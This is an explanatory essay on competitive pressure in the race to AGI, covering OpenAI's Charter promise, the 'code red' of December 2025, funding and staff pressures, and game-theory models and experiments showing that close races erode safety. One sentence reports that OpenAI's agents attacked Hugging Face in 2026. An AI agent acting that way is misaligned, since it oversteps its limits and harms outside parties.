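# The race to AGI and the pressure on the companies building it

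## The claim that pressure grows as AGI approaches

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general AI models. Some of their leaders expect the pressure on their own companies to grow as they get closer to AGI.

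Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said twice in early 2024 that pressure grows as AGI approaches, both times while discussing his own dismissal. OpenAI's board had removed him in November 2023, and he returned within days, after nearly the whole staff threatened to resign. On a panel in Davos in January, he predicted that the approach of AGI would raise "the stakes, the stress, the level of tension", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Episode Less "Nerve-Wracking" Than Race To Build 'AGI'* (2024). CNBC Africa reported that he called his removal a "microcosm" of the stresses inside AI labs. Fortune (2024) also quoted him as saying that with every step towards very powerful AI, "everybody's character gets like +10 crazy points".

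In March, Altman went further in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that his company had "very nearly got destroyed", and that it now thought hard about "how to build a resilient org" and about "a structure that will stand up to a lot of pressure in the world". He expected more of that pressure as AGI came closer, and saw his dismissal as a "preview". He thought it would help to have a board and a team that work well under pressure, because people make worse decisions when they are short of time. He also favored directors who have more experience and who answer to somebody, since he said a nonprofit's board mostly answers to itself.

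The claim that pressure grows as AGI approaches was convenient for Altman, whose board had just fired him, because it would make the trouble nobody's fault in particular. The directors had given a plainer reason, that he was "not consistently candid" with them (Euronews, 2024). One dismissal can't settle which account is right. But the worry about this pressure was older than the dismissal, and OpenAI had once made a promise about it.

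### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

The OpenAI Charter, written in 2018 when OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the everyday definition. A system that matched people at most intellectual tasks but still needed somebody to direct it would not count.

OpenAI wrote that it feared rivals would race in the late stage of AGI development, without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

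OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned rival that comes close to AGI "before we do", and to help it instead, is unusual for any organisation. It addresses the right problem, because the leader no longer has to hurry if the runner-up drops out and helps. But the conditions are hard to apply. OpenAI named no one to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed, so OpenAI itself must decide that a competitor is both ahead and trustworthy. The promise also assumes that one project is visibly in front. If two or three developers are level, each can reasonably say that no one else has come close first.

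OpenAI later listed the clause in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new commitments without the clause. Desmarais (2026) noted the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a milder idea, because everyone would slow down together and OpenAI would not give up its place to another project. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he gave no reason for dropping the clause and did not mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June.

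### Competition, and the "code red" of December 2025

Altman spoke of pressure in general, but it comes from competition, capital, governments, public scrutiny and staff, and getting closer to AGI should affect each of these differently.

Competition should intensify as AGI approaches because the prize for coming first grows. Part of the argument is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which can then do the same. If that works, a lead of a few months might widen by itself, and a developer that pauses for safety tests could fall permanently behind. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards (Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy). Following such a policy poses little risk to a developer's lead while the next rival is a year behind. Game theorists have formalized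 this argument in models of races.

Leads have become short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines measurements of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has stayed on top for even a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay was about seven weeks.

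OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 at the end of 2025 shows how this pressure affects a company. Google released the model on 18 November, and it went to the top of the rankings. On 1 December Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red". Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, based on The Information's account of the memo, that he wanted more people and computing power on ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising, to get them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also listed autonomous agents among the delayed projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1.

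Sun (2025) relayed a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in the month. Some employees had asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, denied that the code red was the reason for that week's launch. She told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months, and the company said outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, as Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. These accounts are compatible, because a company can finish a model in November and still bring its launch forward in December. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. The reports are decent evidence of production pressure, the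 push from deadlines, rivals, customers and investors to deliver sooner or cheaper than safety work allows, but nobody has shown that OpenAI compromised its safety work as a result.

*OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, by Keegan, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on AGI itself, along with the Sora video app, in favour of ChatGPT. If so, the race that alarmed him in December 2025 was for chatbot users, which is awkward for the theory. Google had gone through the same thing three years earlier, when ChatGPT set off a code red there. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that Google's own chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time", and that in a different world Google would probably have launched one a few months later.

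### Capital, governments, the public and staff

OpenAI needed the chatbot's users for their money. Bigger models need more computing power, which a developer has to pay for before AGI has earned anything. The closer AGI seems, the more investors will put in, and the more they have put in, the harder it is to tell them to wait. Altman himself said that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird. Goldman reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion. Keegan put its outstanding deals at $1.4 trillion, about 140 times the nearly $10 billion in revenue that the company had predicted from ChatGPT for 2025. By January 2026, Fortune was writing about investors angry at OpenAI's debt.

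Some developers have tried to offset this pressure through their legal form. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. This allows directors to accept a delay that costs the company money, but the company still needs enough funding to survive it.

Governments have a simpler motive, because a system that outperforms people at most valuable work would also be useful to armies and intelligence services. No state will want to depend on a private company's permission to use it. A company that refuses a government may also find that a rival agrees to work with it. Desmarais recounts that Anthropic refused the US administration unfettered military use of its models in February 2026, after which the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own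 deal with the Department of War on 28 February.

Users also noticed that deal, and some of them boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude. Public scrutiny should grow as AGI gets closer, because more people come to think it will affect their own jobs and safety, and because developers keep telling them it will. In 2024 Altman welcomed the scrutiny. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) reports him saying it is good that society holds AI companies to a high standard. By April 2026 the scrutiny had taken on uglier forms. PC Gamer reported that, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and blamed it for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* rejected violence but was somewhat critical of the call for calm. It said that the people building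 AI were partly responsible for the public's disdain for it, and that OpenAI was spending money to fight democratic oversight.

Employees are another source of pressure. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so each of them should become more valuable as the stakes rise, especially to rivals. Goldman wrote that by December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. OpenAI pays its staff an average of $1.5 million in stock, according to a Fortune headline of February 2026. Stock gives employees a reason to stay, but it also gives them a personal stake in the share price, and so in the next release. They can also threaten to leave all at once, as they did in 2023, and no board can run a frontier developer without them.

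### What can be measured

Some of this pressure leaves figures behind.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a model keeps the top place on Epoch's index | About a year (GPT-4, from March 2023) | About seven weeks (median since February 2024) | Epoch AI; The Decoder |
| OpenAI's revenue | No product, and no plan for one (early years) | Nearly $10 billion (company's forecast for ChatGPT, 2025) | Lex Fridman Podcast; Goldman |
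| Capital: the value of a leading lab | Roughly $500 million (Google's price for DeepMind, 2014) | $800 billion (Anthropic's valuation, April 2026) | Goldman; Desmarais |
| Legal and official action against developers | Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI (by March 2024) | Several suits over users' deaths (OpenAI, 2025); supply-chain-risk label (Anthropic, 2026) | Lex Fridman Podcast; Kahn; Desmarais |

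The index figures are the best of these, but they have limits. They cover only models that Epoch can test, so they leave out developers' unreleased work. A new top model also doesn't always mean a new leading company. GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, all from OpenAI, took the top place one after another in early 2026. The margins can be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as beating every existing model by a substantial margin, but Epoch gives it 153.8 points against 153.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, with an uncertainty of several points on each. Quick turnover shows that rivals are close together, but it doesn't measure how close any of them is to AGI.

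Revenue could raise or lower the pressure, since a company with paying customers has more to lose from a delay but less need to please investors. Valuations reflect what investors believe. A takeover price isn't quite the same as an independent company's valuation, but that difference can't explain a factor of 1,600. The legal row gives examples rather than a count, so it can't establish a rise. It does show that the complainants have ranged from a co-founder to bereaved families to the US government. Official inquiries into OpenAI followed in 2026, after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The families' suits concern what a chatbot said to people in distress, so they don't depend on AGI being close.

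### Whether AGI is near, and who says so

The most obvious objection to this claim is that AGI may be far off. If it is, then its approach can't be increasing the pressure.

Altman's forecasts for AGI have moved earlier. OODAloop reported that at Davos in 2024 he expected AGI in the "reasonably close-ish future" and thought it would change the world much less than people expect, which seems at odds with his warning the same week about rising stakes. He told Fridman only that there would be "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes his later statements that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI and that it would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 he was already looking past superintelligence to whatever comes after it, and alongside this cited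 the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of human-level AI around 2029.

In January 2027, the president's term will have two years left. Anyone who still holds the forecast about that term then must think it more likely than not that some developer will reach AGI within two years. That is very nearly the condition under which OpenAI promised in its Charter to consider standing aside, though the odds for any single rival would be lower.

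Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same company's words. TechRadar found the language of the 2026 principles much softer than Altman's earlier talk of a takeoff that had already begun, and concluded that AGI had not yet taken off. The two sides also sometimes forecast different events. "Human-level" AI, which matches people at most tasks, and the Charter's autonomous systems, which outperform them, could arrive years apart.

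The other doubt is about the speakers' motives, since developers raise money, hire researchers and justify enormous purchases on the strength of AGI being close. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't explain everything. Talk of imminent superintelligence also brings boycotts and demands for regulation, which a salesman might prefer to avoid, and the softer tone of 2026 could be a response to them. A company that believed in AGI would sign the $1.4 trillion of deals, but so might one that needed others to keep believing in it, so the deals don't settle the matter.

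Neither doubt means the pressure isn't real, because most of it comes from what people expect. Investors, rivals and governments act on what they think is coming, so an exaggerated forecast can rush a release as much as an accurate one. But the doubts do change the prediction. Altman describes pressure that only rises, while pressure based on belief could fall if funding ran out or people stopped expecting AGI. Since 2023, the models have improved while investment and rivalry have grown, and nobody has yet found a way to tell how much of the pressure comes from AGI being closer and how much from there being more competitors with more to lose.

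## Why a closer race can mean less safety

Game theorists use mathematical models to study how competition affects safety, since nobody can rerun 2025 with one fewer frontier developer and see whether the others would have tested their AI systems for longer. They write down what each racer wants, add a competitor or shrink a lead while everything else stays the same, and work out how much safety each racer would choose. In most of these models, a closer race means less safety. The models differ on whether it helps rivals to know each other's progress, and on whether any racer can slow down first without losing too much.

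### The leader and the runner-up

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how far its talent and money would take it without any precautions. It then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

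A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company could have high enmity without any ill will, for example if it expected the winner to take all its business.

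Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The runner-up can still win, but only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's lead in capability. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up must choose a level just under s − lead. Its expected payoff is then about s − lead, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than lead ÷ enmity. The leader knows this and picks the highest safety that doesn't tempt the runner-up, which is lead ÷ enmity, capped at 1.

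At enmity 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 gives a safety of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. Suppose a leader who is ahead by 0.1 tries a safety of 0.5 instead. The runner-up can then win with a safety of just under 0.4, which gives it nearly a 40 percent chance of success, where it would otherwise get nothing. The leader has to cut its own safety in response, the runner-up can undercut it again, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.1. The runner-up would then have to give up safety altogether to win, and it has no reason to. Lowering enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety to 0.2 for a lead of 0.1, and gives complete safety for a lead of 0.5.

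In this model, the leader always wins and the runner-up never builds anything. The leader gives up safety only because the runner-up could overtake it. A rival can therefore affect the leader's choices without ever catching up, which matters when a company denies that it rushed a release because of a particular rival.

The model's units are arbitrary, so nobody can convert a lead of 0.1 into months, and the model is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally.

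Speed can also reduce safety even when no developer skimps on precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses Carlsmith's toy model, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level that safety research can handle. Safety researchers use current AI systems in their own work. If developers replace those systems twice as fast, the researchers have half as long to use each one, so they learn less before the next one arrives.

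### More teams, and more knowledge of each other

Capabilities in the 2013 model are random draws between 0 and a ceiling, µ. The higher the ceiling, the more talent matters compared with skimping on safety. With a ceiling of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
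|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk because a crowded field is more likely to have a close second. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

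The risk also rises from left to right, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know where it stands settles on a middling level of safety, while a leader that learns it is barely ahead drops nearly all of it. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. By 2025 developers could see each other's scores on public rankings, which puts them closer to the right-hand column, although they still can't see each other's unreleased models.

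This alone would make secrecy good for safety, but Armstrong and colleagues were wary of recommending it because it also hinders trust. They preferred merging teams and finding common aims. The models of 2026 give a stronger reason to doubt that secrecy helps safety.

### Too many firms for the prize

In the 2013 model, a team gives up safety directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model firms that each split limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

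They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a larger market, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to the extreme case, in which a catastrophe hurts a company equally whether or not it races. If the company loses 100 either way, the loss doesn't affect its choice, and neither would a loss of 1,000. Companies then race as if there were no risk. But this holds fully only if a company's own choice has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. A leading developer that slows down must change the odds a little. It changes them more in a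 field of two companies than in a field of ten, which is another reason a crowded market weakens restraint.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A government that limited every developer's chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

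The same economists think one firm can sometimes slow the others. If a company convincingly commits itself to caution, its rivals have less to fear and should slow down too. This is close to Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top". The commitment needs to be convincing because a promise that a company can drop under pressure gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

### When two rivals can hold back

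At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would speak up for a pause provided that all his rivals were sure to join it. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Their follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), examines when two profit-seeking firms could hold back without a government forcing them to.

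The two firms in the September model choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing, and a firm that matches this speed is pacing. No disaster can happen until a firm's capability passes the level safety research has reached. After that, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. It becomes more likely as the gap between the more advanced firm's capability and safety research grows. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

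The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both pace. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up when it paces and its rival doesn't. If safety research moves at half of racing speed (g = 0.5), α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

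- With a hazard below 0.5, the firms race, because even mutual restraint costs them more than it saves.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does whatever it expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing is still stable, but a strategy of always racing isn't, since a firm in front would gain by slowing down for a while on its own.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with a hazard of 0.9. By their formulas, two level firms would each earn 0.400 per unit of starting profit if both paced forever and 0.345 if both raced forever, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Each firm can therefore sincerely say, as Hassabis and Amodei did, that it would slow down if the other did, and still be right to keep going.

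Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but has no effect on it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. This is because only the most advanced system creates danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a leader who slows down makes everyone safer, including itself.

One way for the firms to sustain pacing is for each to pace as long as it sees the other pace, and to threaten to race forever if it sees anything else. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Developers use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and revealing it. A firm that cheats can then race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, so a longer lag gives it a bigger lead. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, although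 racing is also an equilibrium there.

This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose only once. They can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to give up, because they never get to respond to what the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at every moment, so knowledge lets them check on each other. Frontier developers make a new choice with every model, so the 2026 paper is the better guide on this point. Still, openness helps only firms that would like to cooperate. Armstrong's warning could well hold between two firms that have already decided to race.

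The September model makes pacing easier by assuming that both firms know exactly where safety research stands. Real developers don't, so two companies could each pace in good faith and still accuse the other of having crossed the line. The model also assumes that the firms care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier for firms that also cared about the rest of society's losses.

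### How much of the hurry is the contest

Racing firms hurry because profits now are worth more than profits later, because others bear much of the danger, and because they want to beat each other. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives and estimate the size of each in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models a race among three labs, each of which decides what share of its computing power goes into making its AI more capable. The race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If they survive, each keeps some value of its own, and finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning an extra commercial prize. Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which labs at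 full speed finish the race in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

If one rule set the same pace for all three labs to maximize their combined payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. The gap between this outcome and the race's comes from what Gan calls the hurdle, the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, all of it due to impatience. For a racing lab it is 8.3 percent. Impatience still accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and another 0.5 comes from the shared hazard, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

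| Case | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores who arrives first | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, with a contest half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

Gan shows that the contest's share of the extra risk depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the other cause, the labs' failure to count all of the danger they create. A common rule would cut the risk by 69 percentage points, and ending the contest first would cut it by 63. If the labs first start to count all of the danger, the risk drops from 75 to 33 percent with the contest still running, and the contest then explains only 39 percent of the 69 points. The order matters because the two causes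 multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is three times as responsive to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These figures are less certain than they look because Gan did not measure how decisive the contest is. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then made the contest just decisive enough for that to be their best choice. The model therefore attributes to the contest whatever impatience and shared hazard couldn't explain. Real labs might have other reasons to go fast, such as thinking the danger is smaller than 75 percent. The common rule is also extreme, since it leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is closer to a halt than to pacing.

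Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of a single lab slowing down. If one of the three labs eases off slightly, the others don't respond in the baseline case. With a somewhat bigger prize they would slow down a little, and with a smaller one they would speed up. If the lab eases off more, the others also slow down, but not by as much. The labs' responses also limit the benefit of extra safety work. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs raised the share they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk fell only to 54 percent.

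Ideal open source, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would slow the race to the pace set by the common rule. No lab could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them equally. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### People in a laboratory race

The racers in these models all calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a simple racing game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

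*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that had language models play the game, describes the payoffs. The player in front at the end wins a prize, or splits it if there is a tie. Only the winner can then suffer a setback, which wipes out the prize and everything else the winner has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

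The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. How much they liked risk in general didn't predict their choices either. The researchers found the results about falling behind only when they searched the data afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who checks many patterns will find some by chance.

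The clearest pattern in that search was imitation. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). Being behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). When Fernández Domingos and Han left the first-round choice out of the analysis, this coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The effect may even reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, since those who were ahead seem to have been slightly more likely to choose it again. The paper's title claims more than these results support, but a cautious reader could still conclude that one player's corner-cutting tends to spread to the other.

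The setback in the game hurts only the winner, so the game models a company risking its own product fairly well but is a poor model of a disaster that hits everybody. The players also had no board, staff or regulator to answer to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants rate a question, read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. Of 24 risks, only dangerous capabilities scored as high. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by late 2030 at 16.6 percent (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

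A catastrophe here could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, the second of which is far short of the "doom" in the models. With practical safeguards in place, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks above 10 percent, though all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as a summary of expert beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. The numbers also aren't fully independent of the race models, because Han is one of the survey paper's many contributors. They show that the worry is widespread among specialists but can't establish whether it is correct.

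### When the next step may be the last

The players in the experiment never knew which round would be the last, which affects whether cooperation is worthwhile. Suppose a company gains 3 points now by cutting a corner, but loses 1 point in every later round because its rival stops holding back. If each round has an 80 percent chance of leading to another, the company can expect four more rounds. It would lose 4 points by cutting the corner, more than it gains, so it cooperates. If the chance is only 50 percent, it can expect one more round and a loss of 1 point, so it does better to cut the corner. In a round that everybody knows is the last, it loses nothing by doing so because the rival has no later round in which to retaliate.

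An understanding between rival AI developers could become harder to keep as AGI approaches. Early on, a developer that breaks it will face the same rivals over the next model and the ones after that, so they can retaliate. As AGI comes closer, the next model is more likely to settle the contest, especially if recursive self-improvement would put the winner out of reach, and the reward for cheating grows. An understanding that had held for years could therefore fail in its last months, when the most dangerous systems would be under development. It could also fail earlier, because a company that expects its rival to cheat at the end has a reason to cheat first. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing late in the race was an attempt to address this problem in advance.

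Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms go on earning profits until a disaster strikes and that no level of capability ends the game. The firms can therefore keep to a common pace, because there is always a later round in which to punish one that breaks it. In Gan's model, the race does have a finish line, and he finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold.

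But reasoning backwards from the end can also lead firms to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. At some point the danger of going further outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. Once the firms reach that point, each knows that if it stops, the other will see it and stop too. Either firm can therefore stop first without the other pulling ahead, and neither develops the technology further.

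This result depends on transparency and trust. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. Which of the two arguments applies depends on what companies expect from finishing the race. A company that expects decisive victory has a reason to cheat at the end, while one that expects mostly danger has a reason to stop, provided it can see its rival stopping too.

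### Whether there is a finish line

Reaching AGI first may not decide the race. No model since GPT-4 has stayed on top of Epoch's index for long, customers can switch, and a second company that reached AGI a few months after the first might still do good business. If so, the race has no last round, and the threat of retaliation remains a deterrent.

Gan's results suggest that this reply is worth taking seriously. In his baseline, a lab that arrives a year ahead of both its rivals has only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three labs arrive together. If arriving first mattered half as much, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent, a slightly larger drop than removing one of the three labs would produce.

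Companies can still race when there is no finish line, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do so when the danger is low enough, because a more capable product earns more every day. The turnover at the top of the rankings also shows only that past models weren't decisive, not whether a system that builds its own successors would be. And if two developers think that the first to reach AGI takes everything, they will behave as if there were a finish line, even if none exists.

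### Customers, courts and rare disasters

Economists usually expect competition to improve products, and safety is part of what customers pay for, so competition is a reason to expect safer AI on this view. A bank won't keep using a model that leaks its data, and customers who leave a developer over a failure go to a more careful rival. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of coordinated slowdowns also argue that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in front.

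*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models how customers respond to unsafe products. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and one that ignores safety is faster, but its customers may find out, in which case nobody adopts its product. With the same advantage as in the experiment, 1.5 steps to its rival's 1, the unsafe developer takes 60 percent of the market instead of half if it isn't caught. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, it does worse on average than it would by being safe once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. That is a low threshold for faults that users meet every day, such as invented facts or deleted files. Gan's model leaves out this pressure from customers, because its labs earn nothing from them before the end of the race, so it may overstate how fast real labs would go.

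However, customers can only punish what they notice. If a developer takes a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe with each model, its customers will most likely see no catastrophe for years. Neither will the customers of a rival that spends heavily to avoid the risk, so the rival has higher costs and later releases but no visibly better safety record.

Courts could give developers a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that market forces reinforce liability for small risks and for accidents with a company's own products, so companies already have good reasons to take care there. They have weaker financial reasons to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A company with $10 billion would lose the same amount in a disaster that costs $10 billion as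 in one that costs $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably through a single mutual insurer jointly owned by the big developers. He works for an AI insurance company, which has an obvious interest in the idea but did not fund the article. His diagnosis doesn't depend on the remedy. He also expects the rush for market share to skew companies' research spending, and young firms backed by venture capital to be overconfident. He compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An AI accident like that would hurt the reputation of every developer, including the careful ones, so the company responsible would bear only part of the damage.

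## How spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power kept or lost safety under production pressure

The racers in the game theorists' models choose how much safety to give up, but in real organisations the margin for error often shrinks without anyone deciding to shrink it, as engineers and managers each save a little time or money. Spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with this, and investigators of their accidents have been able to read internal memos and question witnesses.

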